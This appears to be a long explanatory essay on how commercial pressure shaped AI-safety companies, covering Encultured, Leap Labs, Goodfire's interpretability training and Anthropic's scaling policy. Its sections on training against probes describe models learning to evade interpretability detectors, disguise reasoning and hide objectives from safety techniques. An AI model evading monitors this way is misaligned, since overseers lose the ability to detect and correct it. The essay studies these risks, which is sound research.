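By 2024 Encultured had moved from its game to healthcare. The founders haven't said exactly when, so it is unclear whether the game lasted longer than the year the pessimistic reader predicted.

The company said it had started in gaming to make progress on how people and AI interact, had always had uses beyond entertainment in mind, and had come to see healthcare as the likely next step. Critch gave a similar history in a 2024 essay, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He wrote that he had started with the theory of how AI systems might cooperate, then worked on game environments that included caretaking relationships, and then turned to real healthcare.

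Neither account mentions whether the game failed or anyone played it. Two years after the announcement, a reader asked for a post-mortem in case another team wanted to pick up the idea, but doesn't seem to have received one.

It is just as hard to tell whether money influenced Critch's decision to drop the game. VCBacked's *Encultured AI* (2023), an entry in a funding database, lists $4.1 million raised in total, with the last round in March 2023, but it names no investors and still describes Encultured as a video game company. Critch's essay doesn't mention a cash shortage or investor pressure. Neither source shows how much money he had when he dropped the game.

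Critch's view of the risk is better documented, but it had not changed recently. He wrote that by about 2016 he had concluded that the dangers of many competing AI systems were more neglected than the danger of a single system taking over. He already believed this when he founded a game company, so it can't be the whole reason he left games. We can say with confidence only that the founders nearly chose healthcare in 2022 and later went back to it.

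### Critch's argument for health technology

Critch's case for healthcare is unusual because it doesn't depend on medical AI teaching anyone how to control a more powerful system. It's mostly an argument about the economy, and it goes roughly like this:

1. AGI is coming soon. Critch gave an 80% chance of it arriving before the end of 2029.
2. There is about a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result.
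3. There is a further 50% chance that humanity survives this stage but slowly hands the economy over to machines. Mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and a few other industries could eventually supply each other with no human workers or customers. Pollution, shortages or war would then finish people off, probably in the 2040s.
4. Obedient AI won't prevent this, because some of the people giving the orders will accept it. Critch called this attitude "successionism". After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thought that between 1% and 10% of AI developers were all right with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals.
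5. Industries that serve people and have no use to machines give their owners a commercial reason to keep people alive. If these industries do well out of AI, they can lobby for laws that keep humans in the economy.
6. Healthcare is the best of these industries to work in. It helps people immediately, it forces developers to work out how an AI can care for someone while respecting their consent, and one country's progress in it doesn't frighten another.

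The two risks add up to 85%, which leaves a 15% chance of survival. The third premise is even more pessimistic than it looks. By Critch's figures, humanity has a 65% chance of getting past the first danger, so the chance of dying out from the second one, once there, is

0.50 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.77

In other words, Critch thinks that even if people keep control of the first AGI systems, there is about a 75% chance that they will still let the economy kill them. Many AI safety researchers share the fear in his second premise. The third needs much more support than one essay can give, and he had also written about it elsewhere, including with the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

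Critch admitted that loss of control was the more urgent danger. He still spent 1 to 1.5 days a week on it, but thought it was much less neglected than when he had started. He also said he would find it rewarding to help people with their health even if humanity later destroyed itself. That is a good reason to run a health company, but it is unrelated to existential risk.

### The objections

The fifth premise drew the most criticism. One reader asked how industries that serve humans could keep their political influence if machines had all the economic and military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that people must, almost by definition, keep some power over the economy to survive. Patients have some influence over healthcare now because they are its final customers, and he wanted to preserve that influence, though his reply focused more on the need to do so than on how.

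Another reader argued that machine industries would grow so fast that anything specifically human would soon be tiny by comparison. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that human and machine industries each start with half of the economy, and that the human half grows by 5% a year and the machine half by 30%. After 20 years the human half is about 2.7 times its original size and the machine half about 190 times, so the human share has fallen from 50% to 1.4%. Healthcare companies could be richer than ever and still have very little political influence. Critch hoped that human industries would gain enough from AI to keep pace, and his argument depends heavily on this.

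Another reader doubted that successionists would be the main obstacle. People who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's money and power, so the harder task may be convincing them that the danger is real and agreeing on what to do. If so, AI that helps people reason and forecast would do more good than AI that helps them see a doctor.

A small health start-up could succeed completely and barely change the balance between human and machine industries. Healthcare is already among the largest industries in rich countries, and it lobbies forcefully. Plenty of other people are founding health companies, even if the effective altruism movement neglects business, as Critch argued. Critch's claim that healthcare is a good place to work out what alignment means in practice is easier to defend, since a small team could publish something useful about informed consent, for example,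 without changing the whole economy.

The argument also doesn't explain why Encultured changed businesses. Critch's list of industries that serve people and not machines includes entertainment, so a popular video game would have counted too. He preferred healthcare partly because a country might fear that its rival's entertainment was propaganda, but in 2022 he and Hay had considered games reasonably safe in this respect.

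### What Encultured sells now

The health business trades as HealthcareAgents. Critch explained to a reader that patients can hire the company to gather their medical records in one place, research a question about their health and prepare good questions for a doctor's appointment. The staff use AI tools that they build as they go, and they don't train AI on sensitive patient data. Patients can have their data deleted afterwards.

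That rule avoids the privacy problem that had put the founders off healthcare in 2022. But they had worried about privacy because they wanted the data for research on human values. Not training on patients' records is better for the patients, but it makes the service much less useful as a source of that data. The service also lacks the game's main feature, a place where outside developers could test how a crowd of people reacted to a new AI. Encultured seems to have dropped that idea along with the game, although LessWrong's page still described a testing platform as the company's main strategy in December 2024.

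Encultured was also still deciding how to present itself. Its *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* offers help to both groups and lists seven names the company was trying out in advertisements, including BayesMed, CureWith and HealWith.

Critch now describes himself as full-time chief executive of Encultured, HealthcareAgents and a third venture, theMultiplicity.ai, which sends a user's question to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, then summarises where their answers agree and disagree. G2's software listing, *theMultiplicity.ai*, gives a starting price of $5 a month. The product might help people reason better, which is what the reader who doubted the healthcare plan had wanted, but it isn't a healthcare product, and Critch's 2024 essay doesn't mention it.

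## Leap Labs and Goodfire: selling interpretability

Leap Labs and Goodfire set out to sell safety research itself. Both companies work on interpretability, and their founders expected customers to pay to find out what goes on inside AI models. If customers did, neither company would have to move researchers from alignment to a product like a transcription service. But customers might want explanations of models quite different from the ones that worry safety researchers.

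### Leap Labs and its "side quest"

Jessica Rumbelow founded Leap Labs with Jugal Patel, who had a background in finance and operations. According to the company, she was building AI systems for pathology in 2019 when she began to wonder what they had learned from their data. She developed her own methods for finding out, and found that the models had sometimes learned things she didn't know. She later attracted attention for her work on glitch tokens, strings of text that make language models behave strangely.

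*Introducing Leap Labs, an AI interpretability startup* (Rumbelow, 2023) promised a "universal interpretability engine". A customer would put in a model, ideally with its training data, and get back a readable account of what the model had learned. The engine would assume as little as possible about the model's design, so it would also work on future models.

She argued that a company could grow quickly, and that the field needed jobs for alignment researchers nearly as much as it needed the researchers. She also expected governments and businesses to start auditing powerful models, and wanted those audits to be based on sound interpretability. She hoped to slow down broad, potentially dangerous AI by exposing its failures, and to speed up narrow AI for science, which she called "an important side quest". She wanted a safety-focused interpretability system to eventually be "in the pipeline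 of every leading AI lab".

Donors paid for some of the early work. A funder's record of Rumbelow's seed grant, *Jessica Rumbelow*, shows that she already planned to support long-term research with commercial applications. According to *Leap Labs Interpretability Research*, Open Philanthropy recommended another $230,000, about what the invented company in the first section spends on one employee in a year. Rumbelow told readers of the announcement that Leap would probably charge customers to connect their own software to the engine and let some researchers use it cheaply or for free.

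One of those readers saw no safety reason for Leap's side project of scientific discovery, called it "possible safety washing", and could think of hardly any useful scientific knowledge that had come from interpretability. Rumbelow replied that Leap would only look for discoveries in narrow systems, and gave three examples of research that had done so. The reader wasn't worried about narrow systems, but thought methods developed on them might still carry some risk.

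Leap's side project became its main business. According to Rumbelow's list of posts on LessWrong, Leap's engineers already described it as a company that used interpretability "to accelerate scientific discovery from data" when they released PIZZA, a free tool for finding which parts of a prompt shaped a language model's answer. By June 2025 they had built the Discovery Engine, which trains a model on a scientific dataset and then uses interpretability to extract the patterns the model has found.

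Suppose a seed company has records of rainfall, fertiliser, soil acidity and yield from 600 fields. A scientist tests the obvious idea that more fertiliser raises yields, and finds only a weak effect. A model trained on all the records predicts yields much better. When engineers examine how the model works, they find that fertiliser helps a lot, but only in slightly acid soil after a dry spring. The scientist hadn't thought to test that combination, and can now run a trial.

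If the system needs only hundreds of samples, as Leap says in *The Discovery Engine*, six hundred fields would be enough. In *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine*, Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues (2025), who all worked at Leap, compared the system with five published studies. A model can also pick up chance patterns in the data. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on Leap's blog, recommends repeating the analysis on different parts of the data and first trying the method on artificial data where the right answer is known.

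In the same post, Rumbelow wrote that for her "the real promise of AI is massively accelerated scientific discovery". She found chatbots magical, but she really wanted better medicine and much longer lives. Leap's profile for the AI Conference gave commercial reasons for starting with agricultural biology and materials science. Agriculture was a large market. It was also a way into pharmaceuticals, a harder market to enter, because companies such as Bayer work in both.

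The size of the market explains why Leap chose crops over a field like astronomy. Rumbelow had included science in the plan in 2023, before she had anything to sell, so the choice doesn't prove that money pushed the company into science. But the emphasis later shifted toward science. Leap's descriptions of the Discovery Engine are about helping scientists and don't mention the plan to reach every leading AI lab. Helping an agronomist learn about soil doesn't make powerful AI systems safer unless the same methods also work on those systems.

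### Goodfire's investors and its first product

In December 2023, Eric Ho thought it was still early for interpretability as a business, but he co-founded an interpretability company, Goodfire, the following year. According to Contrary Research, which writes about private companies for investors, the idea came from Dan Balsam, who had worked on AI at the recruitment firm RippleMatch and suggested to Ho that they could do AI research through a start-up. Ho argued that for-profit safety organisations could grow much faster than non-profits and raise money from different sources. Tom McGrath, who had led a research team at Google DeepMind, became Goodfire's chief scientist. Like Apollo and Encultured, Goodfire is a public benefit corporation.

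The investment firm Lightspeed led Goodfire's seed round in August 2024. In the Business Wire announcement, Goodfire presented opaque models as a business problem, citing a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of a model's unintended behaviour.

Goodfire launched its first major product, Ember, that December. Ember let customers inspect and steer a language model using sparse autoencoders, the method Conjecture's researchers had tried on artificial data two years earlier. If a customer-service bot was too chatty, for example, a developer could find the features active in its chattiest replies and turn them down without retraining the model.

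Goodfire published *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* on 17 April 2025, less than a year after it was founded. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Anthropic took part. Goodfire called Ember its "flagship" platform and said the money would support both research and the product.

Goodfire was already studying scientific models by then, including Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA. It announced a partnership in materials science in July 2025 and another in genomic medicine that September, with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Genomics models work in what Goodfire called "the 'language' of DNA", so people can't simply read their inputs or outputs. The owners of these models therefore have more reason to pay for interpretation than the owner of a chatbot, who can at least read its answers.

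In January 2026 Goodfire reported its best-known scientific result, a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Its researchers found it by reverse-engineering a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work). Goodfire called this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. Before McGrath joined Goodfire, he and his co-authors had similarly extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster.

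Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion on 5 February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) and the company's own *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The announcement divided the platform's uses into scientific discovery and "intentional design", which mainly means shaping what a model learns during training. It didn't mention Ember, which had been the company's flagship ten months earlier.

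Goodfire made these changes while investors were giving it more money, so a shortage of money can't explain them. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, which Ho wrote in July 2025, already had a section on intentional design, so the idea wasn't new that February. McGrath also gave a scientific reason for the changes. He wrote that interpretability had lacked a convincing measure of progress and that training supplied one, because researchers could check whether their tools had produced the behaviour they wanted.

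In the meantime, customers were buying simpler products. Describing their work on the podcast Latent Space, two Goodfire employees talked about small detectors that barely slow a model down and filters that check its output as it is generated. Both are monitoring products, a category that already had buyers, while using interpretability during training was left for later.

### How a signal inside a model becomes a reward

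As a language model works, it turns text into long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers track whether a statement is true. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of numbers at one point in the model, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. If the total is 2, p is about 0.88, and if it is −1, p is about 0.27. Researchers fit the probe to examples they have labelled true or false, until p is a good estimate of the chance that a claim is true.

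A developer can then use the probe in training:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The probe reads the internal activity that goes with each answer and gives it a score.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The developer repeats this with many other questions.

Training on human feedback works in much the same way, but uses people's judgements instead of the probe. Probes are far cheaper than people, and they can sometimes detect information that is present inside a model but missing from its output.

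In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath described a more ambitious version. For example, a developer might train a model on correct maths solutions written in pirate-speak, which would make it better at maths but also make it talk like a pirate. McGrath's team used a sparse autoencoder to split the planned change to the model into labelled parts, some related to arithmetic and others to pirates. The developer could then keep the arithmetic parts and reject the rest.

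McGrath wrote that simply deleting the pirate part doesn't work because the model learns the same thing another way. He said that other algorithms do work, and described their principle as "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the calculation that tells a network how to change during training). He wanted a second AI, given a written set of principles, to eventually watch every lesson and decide what the first AI should learn from it.

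### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested the simpler version at Goodfire in *Features as Rewards*. They wanted to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small open model from Google.

They started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers, on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked each one with a web search. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to find claims and another to estimate whether a claim was false. When the second probe raised an alarm, Gemma had to look at the claim again and keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the reward was

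reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The terms multiply, so the model couldn't earn much by writing gibberish that happened to please the probe.

The researchers also kept a frozen copy of the original Gemma. During training, the frozen copy processed the new model's text, and the reward probes measured the frozen copy's internal activity. Because the reward didn't depend on the new model's own internal activity, the new model could improve its score only by changing what it wrote.

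The complete system, which wrote 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose one, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only part of this reduction came from reinforcement learning. On its own, the trained model produced 10% fewer hallucinations. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful. The last 13 points came from the false claims that the model corrected. An untrained Gemma with the same alarms and inserted corrections produced about 31% fewer hallucinations, so roughly half the effect needed no reinforcement learning.

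The alarms also missed 44 of every 100 false claims. Of the 56 they caught, the model corrected about 12, retracted about 20 and mishandled the other 24.

The clearest gain was in cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while the researchers estimated that having Gemini check the same material would have cost about $344,000. The model made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so it hadn't simply learned to claim less. Its scores on standard tests barely changed. One weakness is that Gemini both labeled the data for the probes and graded the final results, so the same mistakes could affect both, although the researchers checked many of the labels by hand.

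### Teaching a model to hide

Some AI safety researchers call training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". If a developer keeps penalizing a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought, the model may learn to have the same thought in a form the detector can't detect. Benson (2026) raised this objection in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* the day after Goodfire announced its plans.

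Some invented numbers show why this would be hard to notice. Suppose a model deceives its users in 100 of every 1,000 answers, and the developer trains it until the alarms fall by nine tenths:

| | Deceptive answers per 1,000 | Share the detector catches | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| After training, if the model became more honest | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| After training, if it learned to hide | 100 | 9% | 9 |

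The developer sees nine alarms either way. To tell which has happened, the developer needs a second detector that wasn't used in training. Many researchers hope to reserve interpretability for this purpose. They would train a model by other means, then look inside it for signs of deception before releasing it.

*It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, a 2026 essay, defended this kind of research. A commenter on the essay pointed out that developers who train a model on its behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and if they train on the reasoning too, they can still check its internal activity. If they then train on the internal activity, they lose their last detector.

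### Goodfire's reply and the evidence so far

McGrath agreed that training directly through the probe, the simplest approach, teaches a model to evade it. But he said that fairly simple changes, such as having the probe read a frozen copy of the model, had kept working over billions of tokens of training. He suggested using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing, so that the tests remain an independent check. The training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, whereas a developer can run a slow, thorough inspection once before release.

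He also pointed out a weakness in his proposal. The most successful interpretability tools rely on the same assumption about how networks store information, so a model that learned to evade one might evade several. He called all the possible solutions "currently hypothetical". In *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread about the funding round, he said he would endorse such training for the most advanced models only if someone found a strong solution.

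Goodfire's hallucination experiment gives him some support. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original. But Goodfire's own staff ran this single experiment, on one fairly small model, and they acknowledged that further training might change the result. Hallucination is also an easy case, because a model usually gains nothing by concealing a wrong date, and correcting the date may be easier than evading the probe. Evasion might be the easier option for a model that had learned to deceive people for its own ends.

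The evidence on the other side is indirect too. The commenter who explained why the last detector matters also cited OpenAI's finding that models trained to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning learned to disguise it. That finding was about written reasoning, which may be easier for models to disguise than their internal activity.

In the essay, the author argued that nobody knows how easily training breaks interpretability, and that researchers should find out. The author worried more about retraining a probe every hundred steps or so than about training against a fixed one. After training against a fixed probe, researchers can probably fit a new one that works, but repeatedly updating the probe may push the model towards a form that no probe can read. The author also doubted that interpretability was ready to serve as a final test, since no existing lie detector seemed trustworthy.

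The commenter who cited OpenAI's finding also worried about how developers would use such methods, and expected them to adopt any useful one unless someone had already proved that it taught models to hide things. Goodfire's business makes this more likely. A customer who buys the training in the table above sees alarms fall from 90 to nine, and has little reason to pay for a second detector that might show the improvement wasn't real.

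Goodfire also shapes training in a less contentious way, by examining the data first. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models along with their training material, described how Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. This approach puts less direct pressure on a model to evade a detector. It also suits businesses that train their own models, which, according to the essay, would be the easiest customers to sell interpretability to.

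### The customer Goodfire didn't expect

In the LessWrong thread, a critic asked whether the leading AI developers would be among Goodfire's main customers. McGrath thought this "highly unlikely", and called them terrible customers from a purely commercial point of view. A useful technique would require major changes to a developer's training system, so Goodfire would have to reveal how the technique worked, and the developer could then use it without Goodfire. The critic asked why the company didn't promise never to work for them. McGrath doesn't seem to have made that promise, and admitted that a good safety technique would be worthless unless the leading developers used it.

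The critic couldn't see where else investors expected over a billion dollars of profit to come from. Others in the discussion suggested that it could come from scientific discoveries, or that investors were happy to bet on an exciting field without much of a business plan. McGrath confirmed that training was only one of several directions and not crucial to profitability. The critic had heard the opposite from people who had worked with Goodfire.

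The critic also said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that some of these agreements were secret. McGrath wouldn't discuss the details, but said "we no longer have non-disparagements in our default paperwork". Such agreements make it harder to learn why a company changed its research, because former employees are often the best sources.

Nine months later, on 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose researchers would work inside the company to examine its models: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted the terms, which gave Goodfire's main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Goodfire would report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but would also publish some of what it learned. Mowshowitz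 was glad OpenAI was getting the help, but thought this looked a lot like contract work.

McGrath's forecast therefore looks weaker than it did in February, though it isn't clearly wrong. OpenAI is one company, and monitoring a training run doesn't necessarily mean training on what the monitor finds. Even so, Goodfire will give its findings to the people who can change the training, and making a model safer may also make it easier to sell.

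OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The critic in the LessWrong thread had predicted in February that a leading developer would probably buy Goodfire.

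According to Mowshowitz's account of the report, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. A price of $5 billion would have been four times the February valuation. The refusal is therefore some evidence that the founders cared about more than a quick return, though they may also have expected a higher price later.

### Neurons with one job

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word post about basic interpretability. In it he returned to Inception v1, the image classifier that Conjecture's researchers used for their polytope work. Researchers had long taken neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as one that responded to both cars and cats, as a sign that networks are hopelessly tangled. Cammarata argued that this neuron was detecting a V shape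 found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

A second Goodfire post made a similar case for language models. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Goodfire's researchers switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They could also describe most neurons with a single combination of when the neuron fires and what it does. If this holds for the largest models, researchers may be able to study neurons directly and rely less on sparse autoencoders, which Goodfire used to build its first product.

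Other researchers disagreed about how much Cammarata had shown. One called the post the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford, who had commented on a draft of McGrath's essay, thought the post was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the post would mislead the public about the state of the field.

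Whoever is right, Goodfire paid someone to reconsider an old image classifier, which a company working only for its customers would probably not have done. Goodfire could afford the work because it had raised $150 million eight months earlier, and it had promised its investors that it would continue basic research. The work also had commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research during the talks about buying or working with Goodfire.

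## Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence: opposite policies on products

Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised far more money than Goodfire, Conjecture or the other companies described so far. Anthropic sells its models widely and argues that the sales help it do safety research. SSI's founders promised in 2024 to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. Both companies have since moved away from their early positions.

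### Research first, then a chatbot

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. That May, they announced their first funding round, a $124 million round led by Jaan Tallinn, whom Critch names as a co-founder of Encultured. They said the money would pay for research and for prototypes of reliable, steerable AI systems. On its website, Anthropic said it was mainly doing research for the time being and expected to find commercial uses later.

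Anthropic's founders committed the company to developing advanced AI from the start. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the legal purpose in its 2021 certificate of incorporation, which was to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The company later changed the ending to "for the long-term benefit of humanity", the wording in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. Neither version mentions safety research. This fits Conjecture's claim that the big labs build superintelligence because they want to.

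In April 2022, the month Conjecture introduced itself, Anthropic still had no product to sell but raised another $580 million, most of it from FTX. When FTX collapsed that November, Anthropic already had the money, while Conjecture had only been discussing plans with FTX's charitable fund.

By then Anthropic had a chatbot that it had chosen not to release. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic began selling access to Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had become smaller.

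Holding Claude back was probably expensive, since ChatGPT became the product that most people associated with AI, so the decision is decent evidence that the founders meant what they said in 2022. Their reason for releasing Claude also makes sense, because a second chatbot does less to start a race than the first. But a company that needed money would have made the same decision at the same time. Weeks after *Core Views* appeared, the press obtained Anthropic's pitch to investors about an unbeatable lead, which Conjecture later quoted. That pitch is hard to reconcile with a wish not to speed up the field.

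Anthropic's position on leading the field changed in practice a year later. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised the largest version as better than its rivals on most common tests. This surprised some people who followed the company. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled that a long conversation in late 2022 with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had left him thinking that Anthropic would release only its second-best models and let others move first. Anthropic had never published such a promise, so it is unclear exactly what commitment the release broke.

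By October 2026, Anthropic was telling investors something very different from what it wrote in 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company's main business plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stronger protections against theft and misuse before releasing it. If its models improved faster than its protections, the company would pause training more powerful ones.

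This was a clever way to connect safety research with sales. Anthropic couldn't sell the next model until its researchers had made it safe enough, so even an executive who cared only about revenue would want the safety team to succeed. But it only worked as long as the company couldn't simply change the requirement, and Anthropic revised the policy several times:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
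| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if protections fall behind, and to test models at least every three months |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It keeps the pause but allows up to six months of improvements between full tests |
| 2.2, May 2025 | It narrows the security standard for its third safety level, so that protections need not stop sophisticated insiders; about a week later it releases the first model at that level |
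| 3.0, February 2026 | It drops the promise to pause alone, separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular Risk Reports |

Some of these changes are easy to defend. Testing every three months may have taken staff time without finding much, and no company can fully protect itself against a skilled employee who has the right passwords. The timing of the 2025 change looks worse, because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

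The 2026 change matters most. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not have helped anyone. In the new version, Anthropic also admits that some future protections may be impossible unless the industry acts together (eido-askayo, 2026, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). The Risk Reports come out every three to six months, with room for outside review, so readers now get more information about the danger, but a weaker promise about how the company will respond.

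In the commentary *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, AI standards expert Sharma (2026) wrote that under the current policy, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the risk assessments and the plans based on them are good enough. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if their case rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the risk that other developers already create.

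That argument can be true for every developer at once. Suppose four companies each have a model that could help a criminal. Each can truthfully say that the criminal could get the same help from the other three, so all four release their models, although everyone would have been safer if none had. The extra approvals make it harder to use this argument carelessly, but even with them, Anthropic's promise now depends on what its competitors do.

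### The argument for selling, and what competition did to it

*Core Views* gives Anthropic's fullest argument for working this way. The most serious dangers may appear only in very capable models, and some methods of supervising AI can't be tested properly on weak ones. A safety company therefore needs access to the best models, which are expensive to train, and sales and investors can provide the money. A company with leading models also has more influence over rivals and governments than a group of critics. Anthropic's leaders call this starting a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to avoid looking worse.

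*Core Views* also covered the possibility that alignment is practically impossible, in which case Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and warn the world. No customer would pay for this work, and publishing it would be very expensive for a company that had earned billions from its models.

Amodei was still making the same general argument in September 2026. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he wrote that refusing to build the technology would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast was reckless. Anthropic had looked for a middle way that would show a company could "build carefully and succeed commercially".

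OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published similar safety policies within about eight months of Anthropic's, which is evidence that Anthropic influenced them. But influence also went the other way. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, and less than a year later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not.

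Critics of Anthropic see this as the predictable result of its strategy, because staying among the leaders costs more every year and the investors and computing suppliers who make it possible expect to be paid. They argue that a promise to slow down is easy to make while the danger is far off, and that when the danger comes closer and keeping the promise would hurt, the company can find good reasons to revise it without anyone lying. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and that Anthropic would not limit the pace of its development alone. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but the other measures had to apply to the whole industry.

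Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) described an earlier example. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. Marketing alone does not explain this suggestion, although some critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by saying how dangerous they are. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also protect the companies already in front, but a company that only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to suggest developing its main product more slowly just after filing to go public.

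Anthropic has given up business over its principles. It refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was still fighting that decision in court in October, and warned investors that it could lose other customers because of the dispute.

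Both sides can therefore point to real decisions. Anthropic has been willing to lose customers but not its place among the leading developers. Its argument depends on keeping that place, so it was always most likely to drop the commitments that would have endangered it.

### What Anthropic's accounts imply about pressure

Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion.

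Those figures allow a comparison with the invented company in the first section. An 11% margin on $16.8 billion leaves operating costs of about $15 billion a quarter. If every customer left at once and costs stayed the same, Anthropic's runway would be

$131 billion ÷ $15 billion a quarter ≈ 8.7 quarters, or about 26 months.

The invented company had enough cash to last 24 months. Anthropic had 13,000 times as much cash, but without sales it would have lasted only about two months longer because it had grown so much. This estimate is rough because adjusted costs leave out some expenses and spending is still rising.

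Anthropic has since raised much more. NPR reported that it received a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and another $26 billion from a private sale. That would extend the same calculation to almost four years.

A few months' delay to one model would therefore not bankrupt Anthropic. If it refused to delay a risky model, the likely reasons would be fear of its rivals or of a fall in its share price. Sharma proposed that every AI developer work out what a 90-day delay would cost before approving a launch, including continuing computing bills and promises made to customers.

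Anthropic's long-term commitments are a bigger constraint. Mowshowitz estimated that the company had agreed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. That is about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic must grow quickly to pay for it, whatever its shareholders want, so its contracts with suppliers create some of the pressure that a small start-up would get from investors.

Employees have a stake in growth too. NPR valued the shares held by Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each, though the real amounts must vary enormously. A researcher who argues for delaying a product now may be risking a large amount of their own or their colleagues' money, while in 2021 they would have risked very little.

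Anthropic did warn investors about the danger of its products. Nolan reported that in the filing, Anthropic mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that some of its staff worry about them. Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment might get worse as a result. Few companies warn prospective shareholders about such risks. But a company has to list its risks in a prospectus, partly to protect itself from lawsuits, and the warnings don't commit Anthropic to spending any money on the problem.

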